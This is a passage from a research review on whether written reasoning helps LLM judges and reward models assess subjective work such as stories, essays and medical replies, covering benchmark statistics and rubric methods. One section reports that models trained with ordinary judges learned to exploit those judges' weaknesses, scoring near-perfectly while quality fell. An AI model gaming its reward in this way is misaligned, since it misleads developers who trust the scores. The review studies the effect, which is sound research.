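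### What a shortage of subjective items can do

A benchmark with too many checkable items gives a misleading average. Suppose reasoning adds 12 points on checkable pairs and 2 points on subjective ones. If 90% of the pairs are checkable, the average gain is 11 points, and if half are, it is 7. A developer who reads only the average could badly overestimate how much reasoning will help with writing. But the mix has no effect on the 12 or the 2, so it cannot explain why the gain differs between categories. (The weighting matters too. Mathematics and code supply 48% of RewardBench's pairs but only a quarter of a score that weights the four categories equally.)

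A shortage of items can, however, make a small gain impossible to detect. If a judge has accuracy p on n pairs, the standard error, or typical sampling error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a judge scores 70% on 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3 points, so its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 64% to 76%.

The reasoning gain needs a slightly different calculation, because the judge sees the same pairs in both modes and only changed verdicts matter. If reasoning corrects a share b of the verdicts and spoils a share c, the gain is b − c, with a standard error of

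√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

Suppose reasoning corrects 15% of a judge's verdicts on 200 pairs and turns another 10% from right to wrong. The gain is 5 percentage points with a standard error of 3.5, so it could well be due to chance. A gain of that size would need about 400 pairs to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold. If disagreement among readers halved the visible gain, it would need about 1,600.

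Several categories are very small. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 4 percentage points on RM-Bench's 129 chat prompts and 7 points on the 42 coding pairs in JudgeBench's main set. Repeating a prompt in several styles reduces this error less than adding new prompts would, because a judge that misses a false statement in one version will probably miss it in another. The 10,782 RM-Bench comparisons in *RM-OPD* come from only 1,198 prompts.

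PPE Preference has more than 10,000 votes, so its standard error is below half a point and a gain of two points would be obvious. The larger J1 judge gained less than half a point there. Small samples cannot explain this result, though they may hide gains on other benchmarks.

### Items that are too easy

In 2024 the leading reward models scored 97–99% on RewardBench's Chat category, so reasoning could add at most three points. The gains there are small because the answers being compared differed so much in quality, and they provide almost no evidence about whether reasoning helps with matters of taste.

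The same problem affects checkable items. One reward model had already scored 97% on RewardBench's mathematics and code in 2024. Tan and colleagues suspect this was partly because reward models had trained on the dataset the mathematics problems came from. Strong judges therefore have little room to improve in either category, while weaker judges can still improve in mathematics and code.

RewardBench 2 was designed to be harder than RewardBench, and leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it, although part of the drop comes from having four responses to choose from. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which covers 188 models, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated, but most of the remaining room for improvement is in the checkable categories. The best reward model that Malik and colleagues tested scored 98% on Focus and 97% on safety, compared with 78% in mathematics and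 66% on precise instructions. General language models acting as judges had more room for improvement on Focus, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81%.

A high score can also go out of date. Singh and colleagues trained each of three models as a judge in three ways, using mathematics answers by older, weaker models. All nine judges scored 1 to 6 points lower on answers by newer, stronger models. RewardBench's chat answers come from models from 2023 and earlier, so a judge that scores 97% on them may do much worse at choosing between answers by two current models.

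Scores of 60–69% on Arena votes leave plenty of room for improvement in principle, but how much a judge could actually improve depends on how much the voters agree with each other.

### Seven reward models on checked answers and on votes

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared seven reward models on RewardBench 2 and on Arena votes about creative and everyday requests that did not call for technical accuracy. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent, and the Arena figures are averages over two test sets of 980 and 793 items.

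| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 68.7 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.4 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 66.9 |
| Skywork v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 | 62.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, RewardBench 2 version | 68.2 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base, RewardBench 2 version | 64.9 | 61.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 59.0 | 62.3 |

(Jia and colleagues refer to the vote results as DailyBench, but they also use that name for a separate set of 522 prompts, which has no preference labels and serves to rank chat models.)

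The models' scores spread over 25 points on RewardBench 2 and less than 9 on the votes. Part of the difference comes from the format, since guessing scores 25% on most of RewardBench 2 and 50% on the votes, where the judge picks from a pair. If guessing is set to 0% and a perfect score to 100%, the models range from 45% to 79% on RewardBench 2 and from 20% to 37% on the votes. The spread on the votes is then about half the spread on RewardBench 2, compared with about a third in the raw scores.

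Noisy labels could account for the rest. If preferences split 75 to 25 on every pair, the highest expected score would be 75%. On a scale where guessing is 0% and that ceiling is 100%, the models would range from 40% to 75%, almost the same spread as on RewardBench 2. Jia and colleagues favour this kind of explanation and conclude that preferences on subjective tasks split roughly 70 to 30. But they infer this largely from the fact that no reward model scored above 70%, and a lack of skill would produce the same result. They also cite agreement rates of 70–80% between people, but these rates do not set a ceiling on a judge's score.

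The three newer Skywork models beat the other four reward models by at least 4.6 points on the votes, more than sampling error would easily explain, so the weaker four seem to lack some skill that a model can learn. How much more models could learn is less clear. When Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B directly on votes of this kind, its accuracy rose from 59.5% to 64.6% on one test set but fell from 65.1% to 62.3% on the other.

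Predicting votes also appears to be a partly different skill from finding mistakes. The two scores have a correlation of about 0.8 across all seven models, but this depends on the newer Skywork models doing well on both. The older Skywork model beat Tulu 3 8B by almost 13 points on RewardBench 2 but did no better at predicting votes.

Another experiment suggests that judges lack information about the voter. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o read each pair and write possible reasons for preferring either answer, such as wanting more detail or something shorter. When the judge, Qwen3-4B, was given the reasons that matched the voter's choice, its accuracy rose to 86–87% on both test sets. The test was easy, because GPT-4o had written the reasons after reading both answers, so they nearly identified the winner. Still, the judge could evidently tell which answer was shorter or more detailed, but without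 the reasons it often could not tell which the voter wanted. Two annotators rechecked 50 of the pairs and found both answers acceptable in about 92% of them.

The results suggest that the narrow spread comes mainly from noisy labels and missing information, and partly from missing skill. More votes of the same kind would make the estimate of a reasoning gain more precise, but would not make the gain larger. Several votes on each pair would help more, because they would show which pairs have a clear favourite.

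### Which scores predict the results of training

A useful benchmark should predict how well a reward model works for training other models. Frick and colleagues tested this with nine leading reward models. They had each one score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on its choices. Arena visitors compared the resulting models in 12,190 votes.

A reward model's accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these results best, with a correlation of about 0.77. Accuracy on PPE's correctness items also predicted them, though less well, and mathematics was the most useful subject. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. Training with four of the nine reward models, including both Skywork models, slightly lowered Llama's Arena score, though these drops were within the margin of error.

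The design favoured PPE's votes because Arena votes also measured the outcome and 7,000 of the training prompts came from Arena. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the outcome for style, such as answer length, the votes predicted it slightly less well, while the correctness items predicted it as well as before.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers on seven tests, six of which have answers that can be marked right or wrong. The models' scores on RewardBench 2, a checkable benchmark, had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on these tests. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and results in mathematics, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. However, they used only four reward models, and neither correlation is statistically significant.

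A benchmark therefore seems to predict best when its items resemble the task the developer cares about. A high score on RewardBench or JudgeBench is weak evidence that a judge will help train a model to write stories. Even a well-matched benchmark may not be enough. When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, those with middling and high scores on RewardBench 2 produced almost equally good models, as long as the reward model and the model in training had a common origin. Some of the highest scorers, built from a different version of Llama than the model in training, brought little or no improvement.

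## Tests of reasoning judges on writing and open-ended conversation

If the benchmark account is right, existing judges should show a gain from reasoning when given better subjective items, without any new training. WritingPreferenceBench is the most direct attempt to supply such items, because it uses pairs of texts meant to differ only in how well they are written.

### WritingPreferenceBench

The benchmark described in *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Two creative-writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, from poetry and fairy tales to product manuals, and 20 language models each wrote five responses to every task. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair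 qualified if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

The preferred and rejected texts still differ in ways that have little to do with taste. In English, the preferred texts vary in length three times as much as the rejected ones, so the two groups cannot match closely in length. In Chinese, the median preferred text scored 3 and the median rejected text scored 1, the score for writing with a rigid template or awkward word choices. A judge could notice some of those faults without any feeling for style. Even so, this is a much purer test of taste than the chat categories of the older benchmarks.

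Ying and colleagues report average accuracies of 52.7% for ordinary reward models and 53.9% for zero-shot judges, which are language models not trained for the task. The three generative reward models averaged 64.6% across both languages, but the paper gives 81.8% for this group, which is the score of one model in one language. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging taste may require written reasoning.

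| Judge | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary reward model | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Ordinary reward model | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| OpenAI o3, high effort | Zero-shot, reasoning | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | Zero-shot, reasoning | 61.0 | 56.0 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Zero-shot, no long reasoning | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| RM-R1 from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Generative reward model | 56.8 | 50.3 |
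| RM-R1 from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Generative reward model | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1 from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Generative reward model | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The average for ordinary reward models is also unreliable. One of the four models it includes, AceMath-7B, was built to score mathematics. Its English results are identical to those of an unrelated Skywork model in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

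All three generative models are RM-R1 judges, which were trained to judge and write out their reasoning. Ying and colleagues did not test versions with the same training that answered immediately, so their results cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of the reasoning. The two 7B judges both reason before their verdicts and were trained on the same preference pairs, but their English scores are 25 points apart. Only the better one was trained on Chen, Li and colleagues' worked examples of judging, written by Claude and o3, though the two judges also differ in their underlying model and prompt.

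Preference pairs alone don't explain the high score either. The Skywork model in the table trained on a collection that also supplied much of RM-R1's training data, but it scored close to chance. The most likely cause is therefore the worked examples, which would fit the transfer account.

However, the score is suspiciously high. When Ying and colleagues tested o3 directly, it matched the annotators on 48% of the English pairs, and two Claude models newer than the one that wrote the examples matched them on 56% and 61%. A small model rarely beats its teachers by more than 20 points, so someone should repeat the test before anyone relies on the score. If the result holds, disagreement among annotators cannot be what keeps other judges below 82% in English, and at least 64% of a true reasoning gain should be visible in the scores, provided that reasoning helps equally on all pairs.

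Existing reasoning models showed no such advantage. Among the fourteen zero-shot judges, Ying and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between reasoning capability and accuracy. This comparison is muddled because their "standard" group includes DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which also reason at length. The thinking version of ByteDance's Doubao-1.6 beat the company's Seed-1.6 by 9 to 11 points but trailed the older Doubao-1.5-Pro by 8 to 10.

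o3's 42% on the Chinese pairs is about four standard errors below chance. Unless failed or tied verdicts counted as mistakes, o3 was consistently choosing texts that the annotators liked less, so it had a definite taste that differed from theirs.

### Large differences between genres

The judges' accuracy also varied widely by genre. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the annotators on 80% of the poetry pairs but only 35% of the script pairs, and o3 matched them on 72% and 22%, respectively. Ying and colleagues conclude that models rely on rules of thumb for each genre and have no general sense of good writing.

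Many of these swings are based on very few pairs. Judging from the published percentages, there are only 11 pairs of Chinese poems. AceMath's 18% there is therefore 2 out of 11, and the larger Skywork model's 82% is 9 out of 11. For the 23 pairs of English scripts, the standard error is about 10 points.

The results on the English scripts are still hard to explain by chance. Thirteen of the fourteen zero-shot judges scored below 50% on them, and four got at most 5 of the 23 right, a score that random guessing would produce for each judge about once in 200 tries. The labels cannot be pure noise, since RM-Mistral-7B got 18 right. The zero-shot judges seem to share a preference about scripts that the annotators did not have, and long reasoning did not correct it in most of these judges.

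### Learning readers' preferences with and without reasoning

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained judges with and without written reasoning on the same stories from a Reddit writing forum. In each of the 2,480 test pairs, the story that counts as better has clearly more upvotes, despite being posted later and having less time to collect them. The researchers also balanced the pairs so that longer stories won no more often than shorter ones.

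Generative judges trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78% when they gave an immediate verdict and 72% when they first wrote an explanation. With this many pairs, sampling error cannot account for a six-point loss. The best zero-shot judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that reasoning helps judges on subjective tasks, but it covers only one kind of reasoning. The judges learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length, and received no reward for explanations that led to the right verdict. They may have learned GPT-4.1's preferences as well as its style of explanation. The judges that explained their verdicts also improved with model size, while those that answered immediately barely changed, so the loss from explaining might shrink further in larger models.

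Preference training without written reasoning also worked well in *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026). In its test, a judge picks the best of four stories for each of 1,133 prompts, so guessing scores 25%. Qwen3-8B scored 53.5% as a zero-shot judge. A reward model built from it, which outputs only scores, reached 75.0% after training on about 100,000 pairs of stories. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, scored 66.3%, almost ten points higher than the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The labels partly reflect language models' taste, since four models voted on most of the rankings before people checked them.

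The content of a judge's critique may matter more than whether the judge writes one. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid rewarding judges for reaching correct verdicts with bad reasons. They used 12,000 human critiques to teach a second model which points a good critique should cover. During training, the judge received extra reward when its verdict was correct and its critique covered those points. On all seven benchmarks, two of which test writing, it did better than judges rewarded only for correct verdicts. The judges built from Qwen3-4B had its long thinking mode off throughout, so their results are evidence that better critiques help, rather than longer reasoning.

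### Switching reasoning on

Testing the benchmark account's prediction requires switching reasoning on and off in an existing judge, which none of these studies does. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen3-32B on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, showing each pair in both orders. Thinking raised accuracy from 61.6% to 63.9% with a basic prompt, and from 60.7% to 63.7% when the prompt listed criteria. If thinking changed about a quarter of the verdicts, the standard error of each gain would be about three points, so either gain could be due to chance. Both results come from the same pairs, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

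Thinking usually helps judges on checkable work, but it lowered the same model's accuracy from 49.7% to 45.9% when the model had to decide whether the final answer in a long solution was correct. The model's average accuracy across all six datasets, which included research reports and medical reviews, fell from 57.6% to 52.5%. Chen, Dong and colleagues count it as an error when a judge fails to return a valid verdict, which may lower the score of a judge that runs out of space while reasoning.

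Their results also show that a judge's score can understate how well its preferences match the annotators'. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 58% on the writing pairs. In 62% of pairs, however, its two verdicts contradicted each other because it chose the same position after the texts were swapped, and each of these pairs counts as half right. On the remaining pairs, its score implies that it agreed with the annotators about 72% of the time. A judge could therefore score higher just by being more consistent, but thinking made Qwen3-32B less consistent, raising its share of contradictory verdicts from 16% to 21%.

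Orwig and Beaty (2026) ran a larger test in *How LLMs See Creativity*. Three models rated the creativity of 992 AI-generated images and 1,500 hand-drawn sketches, with reasoning on and off. The table gives the correlation between each model's ratings and people's.

| Model | Images, off → on | Sketches, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.636 → 0.648 | 0.550 → 0.544 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | 0.572 → 0.570 | 0.462 → 0.444 |
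| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.637 → 0.562 | 0.535 → 0.470 |

The best result is a rise of 0.012, and Qwen got clearly worse on both sets. Reasoning changed many of the ratings without bringing them closer to people's opinions. The correlation between a model's ratings in the two modes was only 0.51 to 0.76. Noise in the labels is an unlikely explanation, because the human scores combine several raters and the models' ratings had plenty of room to improve. These results may not carry over to stories, since much of a model's difficulty with a sketch may lie in seeing what it shows.

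### Stories judged by people and by models

Researchers often use a model judge as the standard for open-ended work. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* shows that such a judge can be a poor standard. The study paired short stories by reasoning models with stories by ordinary models from the same developers, making 60 pairs from 20 premises. Seven students of English and psychology chose between the stories in each pair, overall and on five qualities such as empathy and narrative complexity. The judge combined several versions of Llama and Qwen models, which scored each story separately. The table shows how often the students and the judge preferred the reasoning model's story overall.

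| Pair of writers | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

On the five separate qualities, human readers favoured the reasoning models in 58.0% of their choices, while the individual judge versions favoured them in 87% to 99% of the comparisons they decided. None of the overall human preferences differs significantly from an even split. The readers agreed with one another only 54% of the time, so their averages are uncertain, but the judge's preference for DeepSeek-R1 is well outside the study's estimated range of 27% to 57% for readers.

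The researchers had already tested the judge on an older set of stories, where its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with people's average ratings. Those stories differed much more in quality, so the judge could do well by separating good stories from poor ones. When both stories were competent, it had to rely on something else, and it gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. Sentence length cannot be the whole explanation, because the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of nearly the same length.

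The study tested reasoning in the writers, so it does not measure how much reasoning helps judges. But it shows that a researcher who used this judge to decide whether a new method improves fiction could report near-perfect success when readers barely notice a difference. Tests of judges carry the same risk when one model supplies the labels, because a judge can then improve its score by learning that model's habits.

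Model judges may also miss qualities that readers enjoy. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their Reddit pairs and found that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's ratings of surprise in human-written stories had almost no correlation with people's ratings (0.01). If a judge cannot tell what will surprise a reader, reasoning for longer may not help it judge such stories.

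### Training other models with reasoning judges

Reasoning judges look better in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, which tested judges by using them to train other models. GPT-OSS-120B, which served as the standard, scored about 164,000 answers to general requests on a scale of 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those scores. Ordinary judges learned only from the scores, while reasoning judges also learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. The researchers then used each judge's scores as rewards to train Llama 3.1 8B and two small Qwen models, and had GPT-OSS-120B score the trained models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

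Models trained with ordinary judges soon earned nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B eventually fell. They had learned to exploit the judges' weaknesses. Larger ordinary judges delayed this but did not prevent it. Models trained with reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from GPT-OSS-120B.

The ordinary 14B judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly better than the reasoning 4B judge did (alpha of 0.88 against 0.86), but the Llama model trained with the reasoning judge scored much higher. A fixed test would have missed this difference. This supports part of the benchmark account, since a small or absent gain on a benchmark can hide a large difference in practice. Longer reasoning also helped. Judges that used about 43, 200 and 980 tokens had alphas of 0.80, 0.86 and 0.89, and the longest reasoning gave the best training results on average.

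It is much less clear that the trained models became better by human standards. Their high scores could reflect answers that misled the judges, including GPT-OSS-120B. Reasoning judges trained without GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning gave no such advantage, so the successful ones may have learned how that model judges. The general requests also left plenty of room for factual mistakes and missed instructions.

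The effect of reasoning in these tests seems to depend on whether people or models supplied the labels. Without any extra training, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on pairs labelled by GPT-OSS-120B from 79.8% to 85.0%. No comparison on writing or pictures with human labels shows a gain that large. Laddha and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of their Phi-4 judges agreed more with other models and less with people than the non-reasoning versions did. Reasoning may make judges' tastes more alike without making them match readers' tastes any better.

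It therefore looks unlikely that tests have missed a large gain from reasoning in existing judges, but a gain of two or three points on human preferences is still plausible. Confirming the 2.3 points that Qwen3-32B gained on writing would take about 1,900 pairs, if reasoning changes a quarter of the verdicts. WritingPreferenceBench has 1,800 pairs, so running a few hybrid judges on all of them, with and without reasoning, would come close to settling whether a gain of that size is real.

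## Turning subjective judgments into checklists and rubrics

Existing judges seem to gain at most a few points from reasoning when they compare two pieces of writing as a whole. They might gain more if someone first broke the comparison into smaller questions with definite answers. A rubric does this by listing separate criteria. A checklist is a rubric whose criteria all have yes-or-no answers.

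### A reply to a patient

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take for a headache. The table shows how two replies score on five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen because of the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Names warning signs that need urgent care | 1.0 | No | Yes |
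| Avoids telling the patient to stop taking warfarin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Has a warm, reassuring tone | 0.3 | Yes | No |

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, divide the weight of the criteria that a response meets by the total weight:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k)/(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. The weights in the table follow their scheme, which gives 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to avoiding a known pitfall. Both replies score 2.9/3.9, or 0.74.

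A judge can settle the first four criteria by reading the reply. The fifth is still a matter of taste, although it is a narrower question than which reply is better. The judge also needs little medical knowledge, because whoever wrote the criteria has already decided what a good reply should contain.

HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical chatbots by Arora and colleagues, has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 decides which ones a response meets.

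Having experts write criteria is expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues had o3-mini and GPT-4o write them from a question and a reference answer. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 over the first four hours, and one criterion requires that recommendation. This rubric is partly the reference answer split into pieces, so the judge doesn't have to work out the dose.

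### What the four accounts predict

According to the solving account, a rubric can create or remove the gain from reasoning. Reasoning should help with a criterion that takes some working out, such as whether a calculation is correct. It should help much less if the criterion states the right result, just as reasoning added little once judges had a reference answer. The transfer account also predicts a gain on criteria that require checking, but not on criteria such as tone.

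If human disagreement is the obstacle, rubrics should help only where people agree more about the criteria than about the whole response. A rubric doesn't raise the highest score the judge can reach if the label is still one reader's overall choice. The benchmark account predicts that existing judges will show a gain on subjective criteria once a test contains enough of them.

The cleanest experiment would run the same judge with and without a rubric, each time with and without reasoning. The tests of PlanJudge, described below, come closest. Most other studies vary only the rubric or only the reasoning.

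### Judging with and without criteria

For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing benchmarks. They favoured pairs where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, where the request was complex, or where judges had reasoned badly. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers.

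Without a rubric, judges and reward models, including reward models that write out their reasoning, scored about 40–50%, no better than guessing. Judges that first wrote their own criteria scored about 58%, and human-written criteria added another 27 points. The low starting scores are partly a result of choosing pairs that mislead judges. But the labels stayed the same throughout, so disagreement about the labels can't explain the scores near 50%.

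Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also report that judges with human criteria kept improving with extra computation, while judges that wrote their own soon stopped improving. This is the expected result if a lack of good criteria limits how much reasoning helps. However, nearly half of the pairs come from science, mathematics or code, where a good criterion may just point the judge to the mistake.

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics give better rewards for training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini scored Qwen's answers during training, and the researchers varied the information they gave GPT-4o-mini.

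| What GPT-4o-mini used to score answers | Trained model's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and the answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by clinicians | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer produced about two thirds of the largest improvement. Turning that answer into separate criteria added another four points, so a rubric seems to do more than supply the right answer.

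In a larger experiment, the best rubric method beat a single overall mark by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The HealthBench result is somewhat biased towards rubrics, because the benchmark scores answers by rubric and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. GPQA-Diamond has fixed answers, so its smaller gain doesn't have this bias. GPT-4o-mini doesn't reason at length, so the experiment shows the value of criteria but doesn't measure how much reasoning helps.

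*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applied a similar idea to ordinary requests. Four small models first answered each request, and the larger Qwen2.5-72B then listed ways an answer could fail, with a weight for each. This produced checklists for 130,000 requests. Qwen2.5-72B then scored two new answers to each request on every checklist item, with help from a program when an item could be checked exactly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from the pairs whose scores differed most.

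On InFoBench, which measures how many of a request's requirements an answer meets, training with checklists raised the model's score from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training on the same judge's overall marks, without a checklist, lowered the score from 78.1% to 76.1%. Training with two standard reward models gave 82.0% and 83.5%. Only the checklist method improved the model on all five benchmarks in the study, but one of the reward models did much better than the checklists on AlpacaEval. The title's claim therefore holds better for following detailed instructions than for general chat.

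### Thinking harder about single criteria

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether more reasoning helps once the criteria are fixed. Three fairly cheap reasoning models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) each judged 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion, one pair at a time. The pairs came from nine human-labelled datasets, called panels, including chemistry answers, health advice, learners' essays and conversations.

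Each judge ran at its default effort, which is roughly medium, and again at high effort. Over all nine panels, high effort raised Gemini's accuracy by 0.5 points, lowered DeepSeek's by 0.4 and changed Luna's by less than 0.1. At high effort, Gemini used about three times as many reasoning tokens and Luna 1.8 times as many, but DeepSeek used only about 1.2 times as many, so its result is a weaker test of more reasoning. Of the 27 changes on individual panels, only Gemini's 2.5-point gain on essays remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

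None of the three reasoning judges ran with reasoning turned off, so this experiment does not measure the full gain from reasoning. Comparing them with Jev, a decision model that writes no text, gives a rough idea of it. In 27 comparisons with these judges at default effort, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Jev was clearly less accurate than GPT-6 on tasks such as mathematics and code. GPT-6 is stronger than these three judges, but the contrast suggests that written reasoning matters less when the criteria are already explicit.

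A single criterion may be too simple to need much reasoning. On the chemistry panel, the judge checks for each criterion whether a student's answer contains a particular point, and high effort changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points. This fits the solving account, because the criterion already specifies what to look for.

But the judges were far from perfect, so many of the other criteria were not easy. On the essay panel, the three judges matched the human rating only 14–30% of the time. People gave one of the top two levels in 36% of cases, but each judge did so in at most about 4%. A judge cannot work out how generously a particular group marks essays by thinking longer about an essay.

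The judges also made many of the same mistakes. On the panels with graded ratings, the reasoning judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, about twice the rate expected by chance, and 97% at high effort. Another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, matched 47–51% of the essay ratings, depending on how the researchers asked for the rating, while a human rater matched the others about 51% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain this result, but it shows that a judge can come close to these raters' standards without writing any reasoning.

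There is better evidence that a small amount of reasoning helps. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two ordinary models judge whether responses met single criteria, either immediately or after writing a justification. Writing the justification first raised balanced accuracy from 69.0% to 77.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 75.5% to 82.2% for GPT-4.1. Together with the effort test, this suggests that much of the benefit comes early and that reasoning beyond a medium amount adds little.

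Some of this gain may come from how the labels were made. Pan and colleagues used other models to produce them, and two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, settled the disputed cases after reading those models' justifications. People agreed with the final labels on 85% of a sample of 160. Reasoning may therefore bring a judge closer to these models' judgments as well as to the truth.

Pan and colleagues also report accuracy by type of criterion. The table compares GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, with o3-mini, which does.

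| Type of criterion | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Order of items | 61.3% | 89.3% |
| Number or length limits | 68.7% | 88.6% |
| Format and structure | 66.8% | 84.9% |
| Required content | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| General quality | 72.5% | 75.2% |
| Style and tone | 79.0% | 79.0% |

The reasoning model leads by 28 points on order but ties on style and tone, although both judges had plenty of room to improve on style. The judges are different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Still, the lead is again larger on the checkable criterion than on the matter of taste, even though every judgment is a single yes-or-no question. Phrasing a matter of taste as a criterion does not seem to be enough for reasoning to help.

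### How often people agree about a criterion

In *JudgeProfile*'s small sample, people agreed far more about separate attributes than about which answer was better. Splitting up a judgment doesn't always produce such high agreement, and it didn't with medical criteria.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 doctors judging responses against 34 criteria. In most cases, two doctors judged the same response on the same criterion. Doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They said the criterion was met 77% of the time, and two people saying so at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so the doctors agreed only moderately more often than chance.

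The wording of the criteria had little to do with whether doctors disagreed. Differences between criteria explained only 4–7% of the variation in disagreement, compared with 16% of the variation in whether a response passed. Missing information mattered more. Doctors disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out something important, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where the medical question itself was uncertain, the rate was 13.4%, almost the same as with no uncertainty. If the patient in the example had not mentioned warfarin, doctors could easily have disagreed about whether the reply needed a warning. Neither a better rubric nor longer reasoning by the judge would supply that missing fact.

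People agree much more when the criteria are easy to verify. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built RuVerBench, a test of 2,458 criterion checks on research reports and long records of coding work by AI agents, in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They first removed the roughly 6% of original criteria that were ambiguous, subjective or impossible to verify. Two groups of people then gave the same verdict on 90.4% of the rest.

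The best AI judges did about as well as people on RuVerBench. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and people averaged 94.5% against the final labels. On coding records, which average 49,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and people scored 90.5%. In the reports, the judges did better on format than on logic and facts. These results show that current models can apply clear criteria, but the researchers removed the criteria that would have tested the benchmark account.

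None of these studies measures the gain from reasoning separately for criteria people agree on and criteria they disagree on. Testing the agreement-ceiling account requires that comparison, which could be made with the doctors' verdicts in HealthBench or the individual annotations in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

### Planning the evaluation first

A judge can also write its own rubric before it picks a winner. In PlanJudge, Huang and colleagues have the judge follow a plan that separates primary criteria from secondary ones. The plan can come from the judge, from a set the researchers prepared for each type of problem, or from a combination of the two. The table gives percentage accuracy on BiasBench, with each ordinary model followed by its reasoning counterpart.

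| Judge | No plan | Judge's plan | Researchers' plan | Combined plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
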